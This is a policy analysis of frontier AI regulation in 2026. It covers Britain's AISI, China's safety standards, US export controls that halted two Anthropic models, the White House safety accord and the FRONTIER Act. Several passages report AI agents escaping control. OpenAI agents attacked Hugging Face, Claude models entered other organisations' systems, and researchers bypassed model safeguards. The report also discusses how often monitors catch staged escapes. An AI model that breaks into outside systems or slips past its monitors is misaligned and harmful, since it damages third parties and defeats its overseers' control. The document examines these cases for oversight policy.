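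It is uncertain how much a testing law would add to public trust, since few customers know whether AISI has examined the model they use. The harm from the government's indecision is clearer. A speaker in a January 2026 debate, quoted by Parallel Parliament (2026), complained that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed measures while the government left them "in a state of flux". If the government published a bill, companies would at least know what to prepare for.

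The last reason is that the science changes too fast for legislation. AISI's warning lends this some support. In a letter that Burnham asked it to publish, the institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

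As with SB 53, though, the argument is mainly against writing detailed tests into law. Parliament could still require developers to supply models and report incidents, let AISI choose and update the tests, and put off creating the power to halt a release until there is a standard to base it on. Uncertainty about whether safety methods work is also a reason to examine new models earlier.

### China

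In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. They agreed to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. Unlike the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, they did not promise to set danger thresholds or to stop if safeguards fell short.

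China's government has published its own guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee issued it in September 2024, and a second version a year later put more emphasis on loss of control and the misuse of models for weapons. The framework lists risks and recommends responses but carries no penalties.

Technical standards have more practical effect because they specify how a provider can pass the security assessment that China's 2023 rules require for many public AI services. A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, told providers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of those it was asked in a test. Neither California nor the EU sets a numerical pass mark like this. But most of the questions concern prohibited content, so a model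 could pass and still be able to carry out a serious cyberattack.

Unlike British officials, Chinese officials can therefore already keep a service from the public. But China lacks a general law that covers the development of powerful models and their use inside companies. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the plan for 2025. Legislators instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, supports AI development and calls in general terms for better monitoring of risks.

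On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. Such standards could cover training and internal testing, which the 2023 rules on AI services offered to the public leave out. But the agency cannot pass the law itself, and the State Council has dropped an AI bill from its plans before.

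## Voluntary government testing and the June 2026 model restrictions in the United States

The United States has no national statute on frontier models either. Federal officials test these models with the developers' permission. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, ten days after President Donald Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

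### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement and does not regulate. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. They agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026 with agreements covering evaluations before release and research into the models' capabilities and security, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

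CAISI has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. A new administration can therefore change the terms of testing without asking Congress.

Like Britain's AISI, CAISI cannot demand a model or stop a release. No federal statute requires a company to sign an agreement or penalises one that stops cooperating.

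### From Mythos to the executive order

Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company limited to vetted organisations in April 2026, changed the administration's view of this arrangement. Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and his officials had since resisted new rules. Mondaq, a legal news service, attributes the shift to models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale without human help.

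The administration still struggled to agree on a response. Trump rejected a stronger draft order hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Officials also cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

Trump signed the final version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

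Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order run up to the model's release to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. Some summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, instead describe the 30 days as running up to public release.

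The order's threshold also covers only hacking ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not qualify if it were mediocre at hacking. The order does not mention CAISI, although it requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, an online journal of national security law, points out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute to base it on, and the order cites none. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, credits the order with the framework of a workable system but regrets that it left participation optional, because a voluntary system cannot bind an unwilling developer.

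The disclaimer limits only what that section authorises, and another section preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

### How an export rule stopped two models

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, in any country, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the government's records, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

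Export law does not directly forbid an American company to sell a product to Americans. It stopped these models in four steps:

1. The law treats disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export".
2. The department can privately inform a single company that it needs a licence for transactions that previously required none. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter.
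3. Lutnick's letter treated using a model over the internet as an export of the model.
4. The letter covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. The company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The department regularly sends such letters to chip exporters, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but it had never used one so broadly.

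Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

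The law firm considers much of this novel. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau did not already have it. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter applied equally to civilians from allied countries such as Canada.

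In the 18 June *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress also asked whether the department had skipped the public notice and interagency consultation that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the department's powers. The court may never decide whether it did, because the controls have ended.

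Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June to let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The company had added safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

### The request to OpenAI

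OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. It had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and officials asked it to begin with a small group of partners whose names it would share with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed but objected to making such an arrangement "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

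The two restrictions looked different on paper, but in each case officials influenced who could use a finished product:

| | Executive order | Anthropic's two models | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None; developers may take part | A licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | None; a request |
| Who could use the model | The government, then trusted partners | No customers at first; selected partners could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | A small group of partners |
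| Length of restriction | Up to 30 days before partners get access, then no stated limit | 19 days for general users | 12 days until approval of a broad launch |
| Published criteria | None; the tests are classified | None | None |

### The security case

Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown writes that he was reportedly prompted by a US company telling senior officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to the models' full ability to discover unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

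If that was correct, there was a good argument for acting within hours and in private. Anyone who learned the method could have used the models to attack others, and a public explanation might have spread it.

The executive order is based on a similar concern about timing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* explains that the order gives defenders a powerful model first, so that they can repair their software before attackers have equivalent tools. In July, the administration launched GOLD EAGLE to coordinate those repairs. The clearinghouse collects reports of software flaws and ranks them by urgency.

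The council doubts that a head start will be enough, because finding flaws is often easier than getting everyone to fix them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and a small hospital may take months to install an update. The June directive also locked out defenders abroad and in the United States, until Lutnick exempted some of them two weeks later.

Anthropic disputed the danger, calling the weaknesses minor and saying other companies' models shared them. If Anthropic is right, the directive removed one company's products and left the same risk in its competitors' products. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because Lutnick's letter cited a legal category of risk but gave no evidence for it.

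Some critics suspect that the directive was another attempt to punish Anthropic, a view that appears in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, during a dispute over its limits on military uses of Claude. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks after the directive counts against that explanation, since the government was on better terms with OpenAI. But Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties attached, not a request.

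### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's 1 August deadline but did not publish it. According to Protect Democracy, an unnamed White House official told reporters two days later that it was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details.

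The secrecy also affects people who work on safety. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and independent researchers published a detailed investigation of the attack in August. Protect Democracy argues that such researchers cannot know whether the government's review tests for that kind of escape.

The nonprofit requested the documents on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Later that month, it and the government agreed to narrow the request, but on 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* made the refusal public in early November.

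Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site, describes the government's index of the records it withheld, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers only classified information. So either officials classified the framework after August, or the official who called it unclassified was wrong. The government cited a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld, as the framework's legal authority.

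### Why critics call it licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before selling a product. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in Lawfare in October that the United States now has such a system in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also lists basic facts the public does not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

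He had set out the reasoning in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that the administration's steps together let the executive branch set the standard for a model, choose its first users and decide when everyone else may have it, even though no single step amounts to licensing. The directive against Anthropic also works as an implicit threat, because when officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later, the company knew they could take similar action if it refused.

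*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, also describes the voluntary programme as an involuntary system of preapproval, so the complaint is not limited to the administration's political opponents. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) treats the news about OpenAI as settling whether Anthropic had been a special case.

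No rule prohibits a company from releasing a model without review, and OpenAI could have refused. But the withheld records suggest that the government stayed involved after June. Twenty-eight of them, dated 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The names came from the companies' own customer lists, so companies apparently proposed partners and officials approved them. The index does not show whether officials ever rejected a partner or delayed another public release.

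"Licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, and probably of early access to the most capable models since. In one respect, companies are worse off than under an ordinary licence, which sets out the conditions they must meet and gives them some assurance that they may continue selling if they meet them. Fable 5 was already on sale when Lutnick's letter arrived, and Anthropic had no published standard to check the model against.

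### What a statute would add

Congress could preserve the government's power to act quickly but make its use more predictable, starting by requiring published criteria. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* compares the secret framework with export rules for hardware, which use public measures such as processor speed. Officials could keep their hacking tests classified and still publish a simpler measure of computation or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department could already publish a control on such models under its existing rules, and a statute could require it to do so.

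Deadlines and written reasons matter most once officials have stopped a model. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". The controls ended after 18 days, but nothing in the letter required that. Congress could make an emergency restriction expire after two weeks unless officials gave the developer written reasons for extending it. A judge could examine any classified evidence in private.

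A right of appeal would be a larger change. The 2018 export control act exempts most decisions under it from the general law on challenging federal agencies. Anyone who sues can mainly argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was unreasonable. Conner wants Congress to guarantee court review and perhaps give itself the power to overrule a restriction. His example is a president who secretly grants one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. A duty to disclose such decisions would make this much harder to hide.

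Companies would still lose time and sales during a review. RANE warns that restrictions on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. A statute would not remove these problems, but it could spread the burden more evenly by covering developers that now decline to take part. Several bills before Congress would create emergency powers over dangerous models.

A statute would also be harder for the next president to undo. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, then signed an order with a similar structure 17 months later, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* notes. His successor could revoke the new order just as quickly, and the promises companies made at the White House in September 2026 are no more secure.

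## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (also called SpaceXAI) signed a page of safety commitments at the White House. The companies promised to monitor their frontier models, to let people inside and outside the company check the monitoring, and to report the results to their boards. They also accepted that these steps might one day become law. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

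The page is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI. Trump prefers this name, and according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed an order the same day to replace the older term with it.

### From a slowdown to a pact on controls

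Two weeks earlier, the heads of some of the same companies had wanted to go further. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the technology, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all said that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that any of their companies could have slowed down alone. The executives' proposals depended on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. Trump pushed back, and his administration did not want to lose the country's lead over China.

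The accord contains no commitment to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's four layers of "controls and audits" do not oblige a company to hold back a dangerous model, which the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to do.

The summer's escapes influenced the accord's wording. The companies promised to stop their models from hacking other systems or getting into them "in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives as background to this clause a series of disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, including four cases reported by Anthropic in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems.

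Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the White House commitments of 2023, are not among the six, and neither is any developer from Europe or China.

### Monitoring the models

Under the first layer, each company implements "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer wants) during training and deployment. The clause covers "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

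A company could show that it had done this by producing test results from several points in training, a record of what its monitors flagged and how staff responded, and logs of every outside system a model could reach during a test. The accord does not specify how often to test or which results should cause concern. The phrase "areas like" also leaves the list of dangers open. The list does not mention nuclear weapons or large-scale manipulation, which every signatory of the EU code's safety chapter must consider.

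"Unintended" is an awkward word to put into law, because it makes the developer's state of mind the test. Suppose a company tells an agent to get the answers to a security exam by any means and gives it internet access. If the agent breaks into the server holding the answers, the company will say it never intended that, while a sceptic will say the company gave the agent the goal and the means. The test in computer crime law is usually whether the system's owner gave permission, which is much easier to establish than intent.

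The clause does have one advantage over existing law. It applies during training as well as deployment, and it covers an escape even if nobody is hurt. California's emergency office decided that the attack on Hugging Face was too minor to report, and some lawyers think the EU's rules do not apply to research.

But companies had controls of this kind before they signed. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the leading laboratories already have guardrails against cyberattacks and that these sometimes fail, as the Hugging Face breach showed. A company can therefore keep this promise and still suffer the same kind of escape, unless "robust" is defined as something a tester can measure.

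### An internal team with unspecified powers

Each company must also "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems. The evidence might be a written mandate for the team, the results of the team's attempts to defeat the monitors, and a list of problems with the dates staff found and fixed them.

The accord does not specify whether the team can stop a test or a release, or can only send memos. It seems to treat the team as internal auditors, separate from the people who run the controls, but it does not forbid both groups from reporting to the same executive.

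On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Some OpenAI staff saw the danger but lacked the authority to delay the testing. A team like the one in the accord would have helped only if it could overrule those executives, or at least force them to put their reasons in writing.

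### The outside auditor

The most valuable promise is to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. Legislators in California and New York dropped outside audits from their bills, and Illinois will not require them until 2028. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

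A company could prove it had complied by producing the auditor's contract, a list of the systems and records the auditor saw, the report, and its own response. But the accord leaves almost every term of the contract to the company. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors. It also does not specify how often audits take place, who qualifies as an auditor, or whether an auditor can depend on one client for most of its income. The EU's code, by comparison, requires outside evaluators to be financially and managerially independent of the developer.

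The larger weakness is the phrase "as intended". Suppose a company installs a monitor to alert staff whenever an agent under test reaches the internet. An auditor stages 100 escapes and the monitor catches 75. If the company specified that the monitor should catch most escapes, it is operating as intended, and the auditor can give it a clean report even though one escape in four would go unnoticed. Illinois's audits have the same weakness.

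A statute could set a minimum detection rate instead, though proving a high one takes a lot of testing. Even if the monitor caught all 100 staged escapes, the auditor could be 95 percent confident only that it misses fewer than about 3 in 100 attempts of that kind. About 1,200 agents coordinated in the July incident. If that many agents each made one attempt, a 3 percent miss rate would let 36 through. A capable model may also try a method that the auditor didn't think to stage, and the measured rate wouldn't show how often the monitor catches that method.

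### The board committee

Finally, each company designates an independent committee of its board. The committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. Companies already use a similar committee to oversee their financial accounts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

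The committee lets bad news reach the directors without going through the executives. At OpenAI, for example, a warning that managers had dismissed could still have reached the directors. A company could show that its committee was working by producing the list of members, the minutes, the reports it received, and a list of the problems still open after each meeting.

The accord again does not define "independent". A director who does not work for the company may own a large stake in it, or may owe the seat to a founder who controls most of the votes. Even American directors without such ties owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The accord does not instruct the committee to put the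 public first, so the committee might reasonably decide that a three-month delay would cost shareholders more than a small chance of an attack on somebody else's servers.

### Writing the missing terms

To turn the page into a statute, a legislator would have to fill in the definitions, measures and deadlines. The entries below are one possible version, and people would dispute each of them.

| Promise | Definition to add | Measure to add | Deadline to add |
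|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor models | The models and dangers covered; access "without the owner's permission" in place of "unintended" | Share of staged escapes that the monitors catch | Tests at fixed points in training; a report within days of any real escape |
| Empower an internal team | A right to stop a test or release, and a separate reporting line | Number of serious problems open, and for how long | Written reasons before an executive overrules the team |
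| Use an outside auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and limits on fees from one client | Whether the controls are good enough, as well as whether they work as designed | Every year, and before the release of a much more capable model |
| Form a board committee | Independence from managers and from controlling shareholders | Share of the auditors' findings that the company has resolved | Notice to a public authority if a serious problem stays open too long |

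The penalty is harder to choose. Fines are simplest to impose for violations that anyone can check, such as a missing report or a late audit, because a prosecutor can prove them without judging how safe a model is. But such fines mostly encourage companies to file on time. They also have to be large enough to matter to the company. OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion when it signed, and the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53 is less than a millionth of that. A law could instead bar a company from starting its next large training run until it has repaired a serious fault. Developers would fear that more than any fine, so they would fight it harder.

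### The clause on future law

The sentence on legislation reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." webindia123 also reports the next sentence, in which the signers call the controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and commit to them whether or not the law requires them.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. The accord does not state that legislation must wait for these standards, but it gives no date for either and identifies no event that would show it was time to legislate. In practice, the companies have agreed to start work on the standards, but only that a law may make sense.

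That order could produce a better law. The six companies could first compare what their monitors miss and agree on how to stage escapes and record the results. Auditors would try the method at each company and find which terms people interpret differently. CAISI could then publish a corrected version, and Congress could require every frontier developer to meet it, including those that never signed. The law would start with tested definitions, which the 2023 pledges lacked.

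The same arrangement could also delay a law indefinitely. Standards that companies revise "as model capabilities advance" are never finished, so someone can always argue that Congress should wait for the next version. The companies control the pace of the meetings, and any company that dislikes regulation has a reason to keep revising the standards. Opponents of a bill can also cite the accord to argue that the companies already do what the bill would require.

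House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, made a similar argument that day, telling reporters that advancing technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier report by the House's own AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive". If rapid change is a reason not to legislate on AI, the same reason will apply in any future year. Duball adds that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

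Congress could borrow a remedy from the EU's AI Act, which let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready in time. It could give the industry, say, 12 months to agree on an audit standard and tell CAISI to write one if the industry missed the deadline. Companies would then lose influence over the standard by delaying.

Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, also argues in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) that governments should retain authority over the requirements while building on the standards emerging in industry. The paper calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and criticizes the race among companies and countries as "being run without rules".

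### The case for self-regulation

Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued mainly that outsiders would struggle to police the companies because the models are so complex. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. He expected people to use frontier models for good, and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch those who did not. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

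Catching criminals would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since no criminal gave the agents their instructions. Complexity is a reason to hire specialist inspectors, as governments do for nuclear reactors. The argument from complexity is also hard to reconcile with the accord, which relies on an outside auditor being able to examine a company's controls. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models.

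The executives made a commercial case. Zuckerberg said the companies wanted to give customers and the public confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that safety is how companies earn trust. This argument has some merit, because a business will hesitate to buy an agent that might attack its suppliers. But customers can react only to failures they hear about, and some of the harm falls on those who bought nothing, such as Hugging Face, which could not have protected itself by choosing a different AI provider.

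A better argument for the accord is that it came quickly and that competitors signed it together. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to pause because a company that stops alone falls behind. If all six companies pay for the same audits, none loses much. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One problem is that the companies have no way to check on one another, so a company that suspects its rivals of cutting corners faces the same pressure that led Anthropic to drop its commitment.

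### The objections to a moral promise

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsweek commentary called morality perhaps the last word one might associate with corporate boardrooms. That is a little unfair to the individuals involved, several of whom had just asked for a slowdown that would have cost them money. But moral pressure works only if people find out about a broken promise. Under the accord, auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the findings or show them to the government, which co-signed the accord.

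Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks was through "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race that drives companies to make unsafe decisions. Two weeks earlier, Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the Department of Homeland Security, had suggested that the industry measure success as airlines do, by how long it has gone without a crash, though airlines also have a regulator that can ground them.

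David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI but did not sign the accord, treated it as complete and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Some signers were more cautious. Amodei said that the accord was only "a start" and that ways to address AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. Zuckerberg also called it a start.

### Carrying out the accord

Deutscher finds that the companies had already implemented several of the accord's practices, so they could meet part of it without doing anything new. The audits can build on at least one earlier effort, a framework for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives from Fortune 500 firms.

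On the day of the signing, Trump also said the White House was considering a ten-person AI safety committee and that he would name an "AI czar" by the end of the week. Such a committee could compare the six companies and notice if one fell behind, but it would need the audit reports, which the companies have not promised to share.

The lack of dates makes progress hard to judge. A company that has not yet hired an auditor or formed a board committee has broken no promise, because it never said when it would. It also does not have to announce any appointment it makes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is complying slowly or not at all.

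Existing law may make parts of the accord enforceable. If a signer writes the accord's outside audit into its framework under SB 53, California's attorney general can penalise the company for skipping the audit. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a company that advertised audits it never commissioned. Duball noticed that Trump left the commission off his list of agencies.

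The accord may also strengthen negligence claims, because the leading developers have now signed a statement that these controls are critical to everyone's safety. A developer whose AI escapes when these controls are not in place will find it hard to argue that they were optional. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs allege a breach of California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Since that attack came two months before the signing, the accord is likely to matter more in a lawsuit over any later attack.

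## The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have introduced several bills to replace promises like the September accord with law. The most detailed is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. It would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, require the largest ones to hire a licensed private body to judge their safeguards, and let the Commerce Secretary temporarily suspend a dangerous model. It would also stop states from imposing some similar duties. By December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills.

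### From the June draft to the July bill

The sponsors began with a much larger text, the Great American AI Act. They released the draft, nearly 300 pages long, for discussion in early June, days after Trump signed his executive order on frontier models. Besides rules for frontier models, its subjects included workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

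The draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and critics objected most to this clause. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) argued that the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that its preemption of state law made it harmful on balance.

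Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks reworking the text. They kept the parts on frontier models, dropped most of the rest, and made several substantive changes.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those on model development, for three years | Those on three subjects, with no end date |
| Size test for developers | $500 million in revenue | Revenue combined with development spending |
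| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Role of CAISI | Part of the verification system, with $100 million a year | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | None |

Bullock changed his mind and called the July text "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, though he still saw flaws in it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is less enthusiastic. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objects to the remaining preemption and complains that whistleblowers have no way to report a violation. The second complaint is slightly overstated, because the bill lets any member of the public report a serious incident in confidence. But the bill does nothing to stop a company from firing an employee who does so.

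Trahan put forward further revisions in November. Such revisions change H.R. 9925 only if a committee or the full House adopts them.

### Three tiers of developer

Under the July text, any company that has begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", whatever its revenue. (The bill misprints the figure as "10✖26", which is 260. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, has the right number.) Heavier duties depend on how much a company and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

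| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department, and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verification organisation |

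SB 53 exempts a start-up with billions in investment but few sales from most of its duties. The federal bill only narrows this gap, because a company must pass both tests to enter a higher tier. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. It would then stay in the lowest tier, which requires neither a framework nor an audit. It would still have to publish a report with each model, but the bill requires only risk assessments made under the developer's framework, and this company would not have one. King proposes letting companies enter a higher tier by passing either test.

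A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system. The official would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. These requirements could include outside tests. California has no power to set minimum requirements, so it could not object when the company in the earlier example replaced an outside test with a staff review.

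The bill specifies which topics the rules must address but not how strict they must be. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and the bill funds the office only through registration fees. An administration that disliked regulation could meet the 180-day deadline with a rule that required very little.

### Checking compliance and judging adequacy

Large developers need an auditor, and very large ones need a verification organisation as well. If a developer promises in its framework that staff will review a model's safeguards before release, the auditor checks that the review took place. The verification organisation assesses whether a staff review was enough, given what the model can do.

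King thinks it sensible to judge adequacy only at the companies that pose the greatest risk, since doing so takes far more work. The audit is still more than a formality, because the auditor can see unredacted records and interview staff, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

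The bill gives the verifier a standard for judging adequacy that neither California nor Illinois has. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

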